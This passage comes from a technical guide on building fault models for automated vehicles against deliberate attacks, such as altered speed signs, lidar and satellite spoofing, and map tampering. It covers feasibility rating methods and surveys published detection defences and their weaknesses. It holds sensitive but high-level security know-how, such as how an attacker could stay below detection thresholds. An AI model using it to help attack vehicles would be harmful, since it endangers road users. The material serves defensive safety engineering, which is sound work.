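2. For each input, list how someone could falsify, remove, delay or replay it.
3. Trace each resulting error to a vehicle-level hazard.
4. Rate the harm.
5. State what attacker the team assumes.
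6. Set the response that the ADS must achieve.
7. Record what the model leaves out, and why.

An ordinary hazard analysis already rates the harm and sets a response. Deliberate attacks add the list of manipulations and the assumed attacker.

### Listing the inputs

The list should start from driving decisions, because a list of vehicle parts has no entry for a road sign. *A review on safety failures, security attacks, and available countermeasures* (Cui, Liew and colleagues, 2019) offers a useful starting point by grouping failures outside the vehicle under other road users, weather, construction zones, road conditions, and signals and signs. It discusses attacks separately, but a fault model needs only one row for each input, since the same software processes a worn lane line and a repainted one.

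| Input | Falsified | Removed | Delayed | Replayed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed limit sign | A 40 reads as 60 | Someone covers the sign | An electronic sign changes too late | A genuine sign from another street appears here |
| Lidar scan | A false car appears | A pedestrian's points scatter | The scan arrives a second late | Recorded pulses make a car seem further away |
| Satellite position | The position drifts sideways | Radio noise blocks the signal | The position is out of date | Recorded signals give an earlier position |
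| Ice warning | The road is dry | The warning never arrives | It arrives after the bend | Yesterday's warning arrives again |
| Digital map | A speed limit is wrong | A stop line is missing | An update is held back | An old version replaces the new one |
| Operator's instruction | A false order to proceed | An order to stop is lost | The order to stop comes late | An earlier order to proceed arrives again |

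Engineers usually use "replay" to mean resending a recorded message, but moving a genuine sign from one street to another works the same way. The moved sign would pass any test of whether it is real.

Six inputs and four manipulations give 24 single entries and 240 pairs across different inputs. A real vehicle has far more inputs, so the team can't analyse every pair and should select those that one act or one attacker could cause together. For example, someone who breaks into a fleet operator's systems might send a false order to proceed and suppress the ice warning that the operator should have passed on.

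### From a wrong value to a hazard

Many of the entries lead to the same few hazards: the vehicle drives too fast, leaves its lane, fails to brake for someone, brakes for no reason, blocks the road, or continues in conditions outside its ODD. Grouping the entries by hazard helps because one response may deal with several of these entries.

The team also has to record what must happen for the wrong value to lead to the hazard. It could use the graphs by Zhang, Luo and colleagues, which show the conditions for each link in an attack. Two specialists drew each graph separately, then resolved their differences. A manufacturer could do the same with a perception engineer and a security engineer, who are likely to overlook different things.

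If some condition prevents an attack from causing the hazard, the team should keep the entry and record the condition. For example, tracking software might currently discard a false car that flickers, but a later version that keeps tracks for longer could accept it.

### A 40 sign that reads as 60

Suppose someone makes a 40 km/h sign read as 60 on a street where children cross between parked cars. At a deceleration *a* of 7 m/s², which is hard braking on a dry road, the formula already used for ice, *d* = *v*²/(2*a*), gives a braking distance of 8.8 metres from 40 km/h and 19.8 metres from 60.

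If a child is 8.8 metres ahead when braking begins, the vehicle travelling at 40 stops just in time. The one travelling at 60 reaches the child at

√(60² − 40²) = √2000 ≈ 45 km/h.

The deceleration cancels out of this formula. Both stopping distances grow on a wet road, but the faster vehicle is still travelling at 45 km/h where the slower one stops.

Reaction time makes the result worse. If the ADS needs half a second before it brakes, a vehicle at 40 km/h stops within 14.4 metres. A vehicle at 60 km/h travels 8.3 of those metres before it begins to brake and hits the child at about 50 km/h.

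To turn this into a requirement, the team has to decide how much of an error it will tolerate. Let *D* be the 14.4 metres, *t* the half-second reaction time and *u* the highest impact speed that the team accepts at that distance. The highest permissible speed *v* then satisfies

*vt* + (*v*² − *u*²)/(2*a*) = *D*.

| Highest accepted impact speed | Highest permissible speed on the street |
|---|---|
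| 0 km/h | 40 km/h |
| 10 km/h | 40.9 km/h |
| 20 km/h | 43.7 km/h |
| 30 km/h | 48.0 km/h |

Small excesses in speed matter. Even if the team accepts an impact at 20 km/h, already a serious compromise, it can tolerate a speed increase of less than 4 km/h from the false sign.

This also limits the time to correct the error. A vehicle that accelerates gently from 40 km/h, at 1.5 m/s², passes 43.7 km/h after about 0.7 seconds. The ADS therefore has to confirm the higher limit before it accelerates, because a check that finishes two seconds into the acceleration is too late.

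That covers a vehicle already travelling at 40 km/h, but one arriving from a 60 km/h road would read the altered sign as permission to keep its speed. Slowing to 40 km/h at a comfortable 2 m/s² takes about 39 metres, so the vehicle must learn the true limit from another source at least that far before the sign. Without one, it has to choose its speed from what it can observe, such as the parked cars and how much of the pavement they hide.

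The completed entry might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Input | Speed limit sign, read by the front cameras |
| Manipulation | Falsified, so that 40 reads as 60 |
| Error | The stored limit is 20 km/h too high until the next sign |
| Hazard | The vehicle is too fast to stop for a person who steps out |
| Harm | Possibly fatal, with an impact at 45 to 50 km/h where the vehicle should have stopped |
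| Assumed attacker | A person on foot who chooses the street, with no special skill and no access to the vehicle |
| Shared cause | The sign misleads all the front cameras, and every similar vehicle that passes |
| Required response | No single false limit may take the vehicle above 43 km/h on this street |
| Conditions on the response | The ADS confirms a higher limit before accelerating, and learns of a lower limit at least 39 metres ahead or sets its speed by what it can observe |
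| Left out | The attacker also changes the second source, which has its own entry |

The second source must be one that the same act cannot falsify, so a second camera does not count.

The requirement will also make the vehicle hold up traffic if the authorities really have raised the limit to 60 and the map still gives 40. The team therefore needs another entry for cases where the vehicle uses too low a limit, with its own hazard and tolerance.

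### Rating attack feasibility

*Proposing HEAVENS 2.0* (Lautenbach, Almgren and Olovsson, 2021) describes the steps of the threat analysis in ISO/SAE 21434. The team defines the system, then identifies what needs protection, how someone could threaten it and what damage would follow. It rates how feasible each attack path is and how severe each kind of damage would be, and combines the two ratings into a risk value from 1 to 5. Finally, it decides whether to avoid, share, accept or reduce the risk.

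Feasibility has four levels, from very low to high. One permitted method judges it by five factors: elapsed time, expertise, knowledge of the system, window of opportunity and equipment. *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* (2023) presents these factors as measures of the effort an attack takes.

The standard doesn't prescribe a formula. Lautenbach and colleagues propose a method, HEAVENS 2.0, that omits elapsed time because they consider it implied by the other four factors. It gives each of the four a value from 0 to 3, where 3 is easiest for the attacker. With equal weights, the team adds the values and divides by 12. A result below 0.30 means very low feasibility, below 0.60 low, below 0.80 medium, and 0.80 or above high.

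The next table applies those values to three attacks. The value in each cell is a judgement, and another team could defend slightly different ones.

| Factor | Crude change to a sign | Stickers computed for one neural network | Laser that hides a car from lidar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise | Layman, 3 | Expert, 1 | Expert, 1 |
| Knowledge of the system | Public, 3 | Sensitive, 1 | Restricted, 2 |
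| Window of opportunity | Large, 2 | Large, 2 | Large, 2 |
| Equipment | Standard, 3 | Standard, 3 | Custom-built, 1 |
| Total divided by 12 | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| Feasibility | High | Low | Low |

The crude change rates highest because it requires almost no knowledge or equipment. According to *Sensor Data Validation and Driving Safety in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2022), the lidar attacker must know the lidar's laser frequency and pulse timing in advance and have a matching laser and electronics.

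The flooding attack described earlier doesn't require the attacker to predict the timing. If the team therefore rates the knowledge as public and the equipment as specialised, the total rises to 8 out of 12, or 0.67, which is medium. If the team instead decides that aiming at a moving vehicle leaves only a medium window of opportunity, the original 0.50 falls to 0.42. In both cases, the lidar attack still scores lower than the crude sign attack.

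The window of opportunity was hard to rate for the sign because HEAVENS 2.0 distinguishes kinds of access to the vehicle, from dismantling a component to connecting over the internet, and someone who alters a sign needs no access to the vehicle. The table rates the sign as if it were an exterior part of the vehicle that is always exposed.

That mismatch could cause an attack to be underrated in the quick version of the method. Lautenbach and colleagues suggest a first pass in which any attack that needs physical access rates low and any remote attack rates high. An engineer who counts touching a sign as physical access would rate the crude alteration low. Suppose the alteration only makes vehicles block a street, which the team considers moderate harm. The quick rating gives a risk value of 2, which the method treats as acceptable in most cases, while the full calculation gives 4. Lautenbach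 and colleagues call the shortcut "obviously oversimplified" and advise re-rating the highest risks in full, but this attack would not be among them.

The weights in the harm rating need similar care. HEAVENS 2.0 scores safety, financial, operational and privacy damage at 0, 1, 10 or 100 each and takes a weighted average. With equal weights, an attack that kills someone and causes no other loss averages 25 out of 100, which counts as major but not severe. If its feasibility is very low, its risk value is 2 and the team may accept it. With a weight of 10 for safety and 1 for each of the others, the average is 77, which counts as severe, and the risk value at the same feasibility is 3. Lautenbach and colleagues give safety a weight of 10 in their own example.

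Scores can also differ because two people describe the same attack differently. Wong Paz and colleagues scored 42 threats by damage, reproducibility, exploitability, affected users and discoverability. They gave "overload LiDAR" 2.5 and "LiDAR sensor blinding" 3.4, although both deprive the vehicle of its lidar. A team should merge such duplicates before ranking the threats.

A feasibility rating, however careful, estimates only what an attacker would need to carry out an attack. It leaves out motive, so a high rating doesn't mean that anyone intends to try.

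### Joining attack trees to fault trees

A fault tree starts from a hazard and works back to its causes. An OR gate means any one of the causes below it is enough, and an AND gate means all of them must occur. An attack tree does the same for an attacker's actions. Lautenbach and colleagues recommend attack trees partly because safety engineers already know fault trees.

In the speed sign example, the vehicle drives at 60 only if the software reads 60 *and* no other source corrects it. Each half has three possible causes:

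| Why the software reads 60 | Why nothing corrects it |
|---|---|
| An attacker alters the sign | An attacker changes the map |
| A road crew puts up the wrong sign | The map never had a limit for the street |
| Dirt makes the 4 look like a 6 | The vehicle missed a map update |

This gives nine combinations. Four are purely accidental and would appear in a fault tree. One consists of two attacks and would appear in an attack tree. The other four pair an attack with an accident and would appear in neither. The security team might dismiss the altered sign because the map corrects it, while the safety team might dismiss the gap in the map because the sign gives the limit. Joining the two trees at the hazard would show both teams the combination.

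The joined tree has no single probability at the top because the accidental causes have rates and the attacks have feasibility ratings. For the reasons given earlier, the team shouldn't multiply the two.

Software can draw some of these trees. *Showcasing standards and approaches for cybersecurity, safety, and privacy issues* (2025) mentions SAVTA, a method that generates attack trees, and ThreatGet, which identifies risks automatically from a model of the system. Such a tool can identify the risk of an altered sign only if the model includes signs. The worked example for HEAVENS 2.0 shows how easily they can be left out. It analyses a lorry's speed limiter, and one of the two kinds of damage it considers is that the speed stays too high. But its diagram begins with the lorry's own speed sensor, and its threats all concern signals and software inside the lorry.

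### SAHARA and STPA-Sec

In *SAHARA*, Macher, Sporer and colleagues (2015) connect the two analyses before anyone draws a tree. They combine the ISO 26262 hazard analysis with the STRIDE checklist of threats. They classify each threat by probability, which determines how many countermeasures it needs, and pass the threats that could affect safety to the safety engineers. This handover is required, so a security engineer who finds that someone could spoof a sensor can't close the matter without asking what the vehicle would then do.

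SAHARA still starts from threats, so it depends on someone thinking of them. *Systems thinking for safety and security* (Young and Leveson, 2013) introduced STPA-Sec, which works from the top down. The team first names the losses it wants to prevent and the dangerous states that lead to them. It then diagrams who or what controls each action and asks how that action could be unsafe. It looks for causes, including deliberate ones, only at the end.

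An action can be unsafe in four ways. The ADS may take it when it shouldn't, fail to take it when it should, take it at the wrong time, or stop or continue it for the wrong length of time. Applied to the planner's choice of speed on a 40 km/h street, they give:

| Unsafe action | Example | Manipulation that could cause it |
|---|---|---|
| Taken when dangerous | The planner raises the speed from 40 to 60 | A 40 sign reads as 60 |
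| Not taken when needed | The planner does not slow down on entering the street | Someone covers the 40 sign |
| Taken too late | The planner slows down only at the school gate | An electronic sign changes late |
| Stopped too soon | The planner returns to 60 before the zone ends | Someone moves the sign that ends the zone |

The other methods could easily miss an entry like the last row, because a team worried about false speed limits may never think about the sign that cancels a limit.

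*Data-flow-based adaption of the System-Theoretic Process Analysis for Security (STPA-Sec)* criticises STPA-Sec for neglecting security problems that don't affect safety, such as the theft of confidential data, and for giving little guidance on information security. The first criticism matters little for a fault model about unsafe driving, but the second matters for forged messages, because an engineer also needs to know how keys and certificates can fail. STPA-Sec is better at finding missing entries than at rating them, so it works well alongside the feasibility factors.

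Piątek (2024), in *The safety analysis of the in-vehicle control systems*, goes furthest towards merging the analysis of hazards and threats, using one process and one weighted score for both. In a case study of a motorway driving system, the process showed a potential reduction in development effort of up to 66.5%, but this is a single case assessed by the method's own author. A single score helps with planning, but it can hide whether an entry ranks low because the harm is slight or because the attack looks difficult. The distinction matters because a newly published tool can make an attack easier without changing the harm it causes.

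### Deciding how strong an attacker to assume

No vehicle can withstand every attacker, so the team needs to limit which attacks the vehicle must withstand. It can base that limit on the attacker's capability or on what a competent human driver could handle, or it can assume that every foreseeable act will happen and assess only whether the vehicle copes.

| Limit | Fake 60 sign that looks genuine | Laser that hides a car | What stays uncovered |
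|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers without special skill or equipment | Included | Excluded | Experts, and tools that later become cheap |
| Acts that a competent driver would cope with | Excluded if it would deceive the driver | Included if the driver would have seen the car | Fakes good enough to deceive people |
| Every foreseeable act | Included | Included | Acts that nobody foresaw |

A limit on the attacker's capability is the easiest kind to write down, but it also goes out of date the fastest. It can still be useful for comparing defences. In *An autonomous vehicle in a connected environment*, Hutzler, Klaudel and colleagues assign a cost to each step of an attack and search for the sequence with the lowest total cost that leads to a dangerous state. They assume that lower-cost attacks are more likely.

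Hutzler and colleagues' model also includes monitoring that forces the vehicle into a fallback state. Suppose an attacker needs 5 units of resources to corrupt a component and another 8 to evade the monitor. An attacker with 10 units can't reach the dangerous state, which takes 13, but can trigger the fallback with 5. If the fallback is to stop in the road, the attacker can still block traffic. The team should set one limit for attacks that make the vehicle dangerous and another for attacks that only make it stop. The resource figures in the model are experts' estimates. The model also covers a Level 2 vehicle, whose driver must be able to take back control.

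Comparing the vehicle with a human driver would remove the speed sign entry from the fault model, because a well-made fake would deceive a visitor too, but the child would be no safer. The comparison also understates the risk from a fleet. Many human drivers on the street are local and know that the limit is 40, whereas identical vehicles with the same gap in their maps would all obey the sign. The comparison appeals to regulators because the public already accepts the risks of human driving. HORIBA MIRA's *Automated Vehicle Safety Assurance* (2022), a report for Britain's Department for Transport on low-speed automated vehicles, lists a "competent and careful" driver among the comparators that a manufacturer may use.

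Taking the act as given avoids both problems. HORIBA MIRA does this for wireless data, recommending that vehicles using such data stay safe even if the signals are lost or corrupted, by accident or malice. The team doesn't need to know who sent a false message or how much it cost. But "foreseeable" has no natural boundary, and the list of required responses may grow beyond what any vehicle can achieve. For example, a vehicle could hardly move if it had to stay safe even when its map, cameras, lidar and radio were all falsified at once.

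A sensible compromise is to assume that any single input can be falsified, whatever the attacker's skill. The team can also include combinations of falsified inputs that share a cause, and use the attacker's capability to decide which other combinations to add. At a minimum, the vehicle must always cope with an alteration that would not have fooled a competent human driver. This approach still leaves out expert attackers who coordinate several separate attacks, and the team should state that in the safety case.

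### Recording exclusions and revising the list

ISO/SAE 21434 requires a written claim for each risk that the manufacturer accepts or transfers. According to Lautenbach and colleagues, the claim explains why the risk is acceptable, which assumptions this depends on and what would be a reason to reconsider the decision. Entries left out of a fault model should be documented in the same way, because a later reader can't tell from a bare list of exclusions whether the reasons still hold.

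Some reasons for excluding an attack from the analysis are better than others. Wong Paz and colleagues expect that people will rarely smash a camera or cover the lidar, partly because such acts are "loud and obvious", and add that the damage can be quickly detected. Quick detection is the better reason because the manufacturer can test it, whereas the rarity of such acts is a guess about people. It also suggests a requirement that the vehicle stop safely after losing any one sensor. With that requirement in place, the team does not need to exclude the act.

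A claim for the lidar attack might read: "Accepted for vehicles travelling above 60 km/h, because the attacker must keep a custom-built laser aimed at a moving target. Reopen if anyone demonstrates automatic aiming at that speed or sells a suitable device." If a device went on sale that a moderately skilled buyer could use with public information, the ratings would immediately rise to 2 for expertise and 3 for both knowledge and equipment. The total would go from 6 to 10 out of 12, and the feasibility from low to high, without any change to the vehicle. The rating for the computed stickers could change even faster. Once their designer posts a printable file, anyone can use it, and the attack rates 0.92, the same as the crude one.

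New attack methods, software updates, a change of map supplier and a move to another city are all reasons to revise the list. An update may remove a condition that used to block an attack, and a new map supplier may share a source with the old one. HORIBA MIRA recommends that the operator define the exact routes or area of a service and examine them for hazards specific to the place. For deliberate attacks, that means looking for signs within easy reach, crossings hidden by parked cars and streets where the map has gaps.

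HORIBA MIRA also recommends using data from vehicles in service to check the assumptions in the safety case. Every disagreement between a sign and the map is worth recording, even if nothing happened because the vehicle was behind a slow lorry. If the records show that a vehicle exceeded 43 km/h even once on the example street, the entry's required response has failed, whether or not anyone was crossing.

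ISO/SAE 21434 does not specify how to update a finished analysis. A manufacturer can make updates manageable by giving each entry an owner, a date and a list of the software versions and vehicle models it covers. When a new attack appears, the team first checks whether it produces an error already in the analysis. For example, a drone that projects a false 60 speed limit onto a wall causes the vehicle to store the same limit as the altered sign does, so the existing response may be enough. The team still needs to revise the assumed attacker, the feasibility rating and any assumption that the false sign stays in place long enough for someone to find it.

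## Detecting false inputs and keeping the vehicle safe

Each entry in the fault model sets a required response, such as staying below 43 km/h whatever speed the sign shows. To meet this requirement, the ADS has to detect that an input is false or drive in a way that is safe even if the input is false. Most detection methods compare the input with something an attacker would have to falsify separately, such as a map, another sensor or the readings from a moment earlier.

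In *Potential Sources of Sensor Data Anomalies for Autonomous Vehicles*, Zhao, Fang and colleagues (2024) trace abnormal readings to four sources: failed components, surroundings that the vehicle can't cope with, cyber-attacks, and faulty or badly designed sensors. The same symptom can come from several of these sources, so an alarm alone doesn't identify the cause. The vehicle's response therefore has to be safe whether the cause is a laser or a loose connector.

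False alarms also limit how the vehicle can respond. *GPS-IDS* (2024), a detector of satellite spoofing, missed no attacks in simulated data but raised false alarms on 0.76% of normal readings. At ten readings a second, that would mean a false alarm about every 13 seconds. A vehicle can't stop each time, so its software has to wait for more evidence, which gives a real attacker more time.

### Checking the position against the map

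The satellite attack described earlier pushes a vehicle out of its lane while the software's estimated position stays near the centre. A camera that detects the lane lines can expose the difference. Shen, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Lateral-Direction Localization Attack in High-Level Autonomous Driving*, calculate the vehicle's distance from the lane centre twice, once from its estimated position on the map (*D*_map) and once from the lane lines (*D*_camera). They then update a running score *S* up to 20 times a second:

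new *S* = max(0, old *S* + |*D*_map − *D*_camera| − 0.6)

The alarm sounds when the score *S* exceeds 0.1, with distances in metres. A disagreement below 0.6 metres lowers the score, so ordinary measurement noise doesn't build up.

The check detected all 562 attacks in four recordings of real driving, usually before the deviation reached half a metre, and raised no false alarms. It also raised none on a night drive of about 25 km, but that drive was too short to rule out a rate of about one false alarm every 8 km.

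The check doesn't work where there are no lane lines, such as in the middle of a junction. This gap rarely helps an attacker, who can't control when the position estimate fails. Of the 1,813 attack attempts that Shen, Luo and colleagues examined, only 15 succeeded where there were no lane lines.

An attacker who knows the thresholds can keep the disagreement just below them. Shen, Luo and colleagues calculate that the vehicle could then deviate by 0.7 metres, about enough to touch the lane line. If the attacker also knew where the lane detector would make an unusually large error, the deviation could reach 1.29 metres, just short of the 1.3 metres that counted as a successful attack on a local road. They did not consider an attacker who falsifies the satellite signal and the lane lines together.

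### Comparing sensors and vehicles

A vehicle can also require its camera and lidar to agree before it accepts that an object is real. Khan (2026), in *Cross-Modal Phantom*, tested this idea by adding a matching false object to the camera and lidar data of 400 recorded street scenes. The changes imitated the effects of an infrared projection on the camera and of electromagnetic interference that injects false signals into the lidar. They deceived the perception software in 85.5% of cases. Agreement between sensors therefore doesn't prove that an object exists, though the study didn't test whether anyone could carry out both attacks at once on a moving car.

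*Navigating Threats* describes a defence in which nearby vehicles exchange and compare lidar scans. It relies on a spoofing attack typically affecting only one vehicle at a time, so a false car should be missing from the neighbours' scans. The defence fails if a neighbour sends false data, or if the attacker uses a physical object that misleads every lidar that scans it.

### Checking consistency over time

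Real cars don't appear from nowhere or jump sideways. *Temporal Consistency Checks to Detect LiDAR Spoofing Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2021) predicts how objects will move and compares each new detection with the prediction. For false cars inserted into single lidar scans, it reports a detection rate above 98% and a recall of 91%. (Recall normally means the share of attacks that a detector catches.)

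A false car is harder to detect if it moves smoothly. *FlyTrap* (Xie, Fakih and colleagues, 2025) describes a patterned umbrella that makes a camera drone misjudge its distance from the person it is following and fly too close. Existing consistency checks could detect earlier attacks on such tracking software, so the researchers designed the pattern to keep the apparent movement plausible from frame to frame, and they report that it evaded the checks. The experiment involved drones, but an attacker could use the same approach on a road vehicle. The gradual shifts in shared perception data described earlier also evade defences by keeping each change small.

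### Checking physical plausibility

A solid car blocks laser light, so a lidar should record no points behind it. If an attacker fakes a car with only a few points, other pulses still reach the real background, and the lidar records points behind the false car. *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* uses this rule in a defence called CARLO, which cut the average success rate of attacks from about 80% to 5.5%. A second design, SVF, builds the same information into the neural network and cut the rate to 2.3%. A false car with thousands of points should be harder to detect, because fewer pulses reach the background.

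*Shadow-Catcher* (Lupu, 2020) checks the empty region, or shadow, that a real object leaves behind it in a lidar scan. It identified abnormal shadows with more than 94% accuracy and took at most about 0.02 seconds per object on average. Other defences look for a shadow without an object, which may mean that someone has hidden a car or pedestrian. According to Curran and colleagues, an attacker may respond by covering the shadow with more false points.

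An independent test gave weaker results for all three methods. *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles* (2021) found that CARLO and SVF protected only the area close in front of the vehicle. Shadow-Catcher performed poorly even against simple attacks because its estimates of the shadows were noisy.

Another plausibility check predicts the vehicle's movement from its steering and speed, then compares the result with the satellite position. This works well on small drones and rovers, but when Shen, Luo and colleagues applied one such method to cars, it did only slightly better than guessing. On one recording, the predicted position was off by more than a metre on average within a second, while an attacker on a narrow road may need to shift the car by less than half a metre.

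Some checks rarely raise false alarms but miss many attacks. *The Spectrum Strikes Back* (2026) describes a check that searches camera images for the bright patches left by a near-infrared display placed on a road sign. In tests on more than 180,000 images, the check passed at least 99.97% of the normal images. It detected 98.9% of the attacks on a stop sign at night, but only 55.5% of those on a 30 km/h sign with a 20 cm display.

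### Checking where a signal came from

A signature on a V2X message shows which enrolled device sent it, but not whether the message is true. Some lidars also check the source of a signal, using the pulse fingerprints described earlier to recognise their own echoes. *A Survey on Adversarial Robustness of LiDAR-based Machine Learning Perception* (2024) calls these fingerprints effective but not foolproof, because false pulses sent at certain frequencies can still match the pattern.

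Checking a message's content can help, but it may reveal a conflict without resolving it. If two messages put different cars in the same place, at least one is false, but *Context-Aware Misbehavior Detection Scheme for Vehicular Ad Hoc Networks* (2019) notes that the receiver can't tell which.

### Making recognition harder to mislead

Developers can also try to make the neural network itself more robust. In adversarial training, they add altered images to the training data so that the network learns to label them correctly. Curran and colleagues write that this might slightly reduce performance in normal conditions. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) found a larger drop. Across 186 adversarially trained networks in four groups, average accuracy on ordinary images was 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points below that of comparable networks with normal training. In the group trained on ImageNet, a large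 set of everyday photographs, average accuracy was 73.1% on ordinary images and 46.7% under attack. The attacks made faint changes across the whole image, so these figures are weak evidence of how well the networks would handle stickers.

Certified defences offer a guarantee against stickers up to a stated size. One such defence, PatchCleanser, masks part of the image and classifies what remains, then repeats this with masks in other positions and in pairs. At least one mask will completely cover any sticker up to the stated size. If the network labels a clean image correctly under every pair of masks, no such sticker can change the final result. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) reports that PatchCleanser could guarantee the correct label for 62.1% of ImageNet pictures against a patch covering 2% of the image.

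Traffic signs are harder because a mask can hide the digits. In *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026) found that PatchCleanser with a normally trained network could certify only 4.8% of German traffic signs. With a smaller network, it certified none of the 651 speed limit images, since signs for 30, 50 and 80 look the same without their digits. They then trained the networks on masked signs.

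| Network and defence | Accuracy on normal signs | Accuracy with a patch | Guaranteed correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal training, no defence | 99.2% | 76.6% | None |
| Normal training with PatchCleanser | 96.1% | 74.6% | 4.8% |
| Training on masked signs with PatchCleanser | 93.7% | 85.7% | 60.0% |

The better protection therefore lowered ordinary accuracy by 5.5 percentage points and still left 40% of signs without a guarantee. Saxena and colleagues tested only digital patches covering 2.4% of the image, and aimed them at the undefended network. The guarantee doesn't cover larger stickers, and no improvement in recognition helps when someone replaces the whole sign with a convincing fake.

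### When the map, camera and V2X disagree

A second channel protects the vehicle only if an attack that falsifies the first doesn't also falsify the second. The lane camera helped against satellite spoofing because the vehicle's positioning software barely used lane lines. Someone on the street can change the speed limit that the camera reads, but would have to get into the map supplier's systems to change the one in the map. A V2X message from a roadside unit would be a third channel, unless the unit takes its speed limits from the same database as the map.

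If the three sources give different limits for a street, the software could take the lowest, follow the majority, or weight each source by how far the developers trust it. With fixed weights, if one source outweighs the other two combined, the software always uses that source's limit. Otherwise, it uses any limit that two sources share, so the result differs from a majority vote only when all three limits differ. The last column of the table assumes that the map outweighs the other two sources combined.

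| Situation | True limit | Map / camera / V2X | Lowest | Majority | Map outweighs the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone alters the sign | 40 | 40 / 60 / 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Someone puts up a false 5 km/h sign | 40 | 40 / 5 / 40 | 5 | 40 | 40 |
| Someone alters the sign, and the map is out of date | 40 | 60 / 60 / 40 | 40 | 60 | 60 |
| An intruder changes the map | 40 | 60 / 40 / 40 | 40 | 40 | 60 |
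| An intruder changes a database behind both map and V2X | 40 | 60 / 40 / 60 | 40 | 60 | 60 |
| Roadworks lower the limit, but only the sign shows it | 30 | 40 / 30 / 40 | 30 | 40 | 40 |

Taking the lowest speed limit never makes the vehicle speed in these examples, but anyone with a printed sign can exploit this rule to slow traffic. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) tested computer-generated signs on the sign recognition of production cars. The cars displayed a false 5 km/h limit or a false "children crossing" warning in 97% of runs overall. The test covered only the cars' displays, but a vehicle that obeyed the lowest limit would have slowed almost to walking pace.

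A majority vote among the sources rejects the false 5 km/h sign, but an attacker can still defeat the vote by controlling two sources, or just one if another is already wrong. The vote also gives the wrong result in the roadworks case, even without an attack. Giving the map the most weight would move the opportunity for attack from people on the street to anyone who can change the map, and their false speed limits would reach the whole fleet.

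Weights can also change with the situation. After an alarm, the method of Shen, Luo and colleagues gives less weight to whichever source reports larger deviations from the lane centre. It adds up each source's recent deviations and divides each sum by the geometric mean of the two sums. If the estimated position has deviated by a total of 4 metres and the camera reading by 1, the geometric mean is √(4 × 1) = 2, which gives uncertainties of 2 and 0.5. On these figures alone, the camera would count four times as much as the position. An attacker who wants more influence has to report smaller deviations, which do less harm.

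This works for steering because both directions are dangerous. With speed limits, distrusting whichever source would cause faster driving amounts to always obeying the lowest value, and has the same weakness. A reasonable compromise is to confirm any increase before accelerating, and to slow down at once for a decrease, but only to a speed plausible for the road until the lower limit is confirmed. A false 5 km/h sign on a through street might then slow the vehicle from 40 to 30 km/h while it looks for confirmation from other traffic or the next sign, so the attacker would still cause a small delay.

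### Slowing down, dropping a source and asking for help

Slowing down is usually the mildest response. Halving the speed cuts the braking distance to a quarter and gives the software more time to gather evidence. But slowing down doesn't correct a false position, and a vehicle moving much more slowly than the traffic around it creates a new danger.

Excluding the affected source works if the software can identify it and drive without it. Continuing to use the false data is dangerous even after the software detects the attack. Shen, Luo and colleagues tested a simple emergency stop in which the vehicle braked as soon as the alarm sounded but kept steering by the falsified position. On one motorway recording, more than 75% of the attacks still moved the vehicle far enough to succeed.

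Their full response combined braking with the weighted position estimate. Braking at 4 m/s² from the average motorway speed of 27.3 m/s takes about seven seconds and 93 metres, so the vehicle has to stay in its lane for some time after the alarm. In four motorway cases it briefly moved far enough sideways to touch the lane line, but in all 562 it stopped inside the lane.

The vehicle may also ask remote staff for help. *Too Afraid to Drive* (Wan, Shen and colleagues, 2022) describes a video of a Waymo taxi that got stuck beside traffic cones, though they weren't blocking its way. The taxi called remote staff twice, which made the problem worse, and a roadside team eventually had to come. The trip took more than ten minutes longer than it should have.

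Remote help is also limited. If 1,000 vehicles call 20 staff at once and each call takes three minutes, the last vehicle waits two and a half hours. An attacker might cause these calls, or block the mobile network so that none gets through. The vehicle therefore needs a safe response that doesn't depend on remote help.

If no milder response is enough, the vehicle has to reach a minimal risk condition. Any check that can trigger a stop also gives an attacker a way to cause one. For example, comparing satellite positions with the lane camera's data exposes false positions, but someone who falsifies the lane lines can create the same mismatch and stop the vehicle.

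### How ordinary objects can stop a vehicle

An attacker may not need to falsify any input to disrupt a vehicle. Wan and colleagues looked for situations in which ordinary objects, such as cardboard boxes or parked bicycles, make the planning software stop the vehicle or give up a manoeuvre when the way is clear. They tested the planners of two open-source driving systems, Apollo (versions 3.0 and 5.0) and Autoware.

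The researchers first wrote rules for what the vehicle should do in eight kinds of driving situation. One rule was that the vehicle should keep driving if all stationary objects are outside its lane. Their testing tool, PlanFuzz, then added objects to simulated scenes and moved any that broke the rules to the nearest permitted position. It measured how close the planner's code had come to an unwanted decision, kept the scenes that came closest and altered them again. The planner received the exact size and position of every object, so perception errors couldn't explain the results.

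Wan and colleagues found nine flaws, seven in both versions of Apollo and two in Autoware. Seven of the nine could cause a permanent stop, one could prevent a necessary lane change, and one could cause emergency braking. A general-purpose testing tool found none of them in 24 hours.

| Situation | What the planner did | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Objects beside a narrow lane | Treated the empty lane as blocked | It kept too wide a safety margin from the objects |
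| Bicycles parked near a four-way stop | Waited for them to go first | It counted them as traffic waiting at the junction |
| A pedestrian standing near a crossing | Stopped before the crossing | It assumed that the pedestrian might step out |
| A car following in the same lane | Gave up a lane change | It treated the car as if it were in the next lane |

Apollo sensibly kept 0.4 metres away from stationary objects on each side, but this margin stopped it from passing through the narrow lane. The lane was 2.7 metres wide with objects just outside both edges, so the margin left 1.9 metres for a vehicle that the software took to be 2.11 metres wide. A margin of 0.29 metres would have let the vehicle through, but would also have brought it closer to every other stationary object on the road.

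In a simulation of a similar flaw in Autoware, the vehicle stayed still for about 30 minutes on an empty road, and a check of the code confirmed that it would never have moved. Wan and colleagues also manually drove a real car past a box and a bin in a car park and fed its lidar data to Autoware. The planner decided to stop in every frame.

One of the nine flaws was probably a programming mistake. The other eight came from cautious settings or logic, which developers can't relax without affecting safety. Wan and colleagues suggest margins that change with the vehicle's speed, since a slow vehicle needs less room. Their method can't show that a planner has no such flaws, and they could test only open-source software.

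### When a stop is itself dangerous

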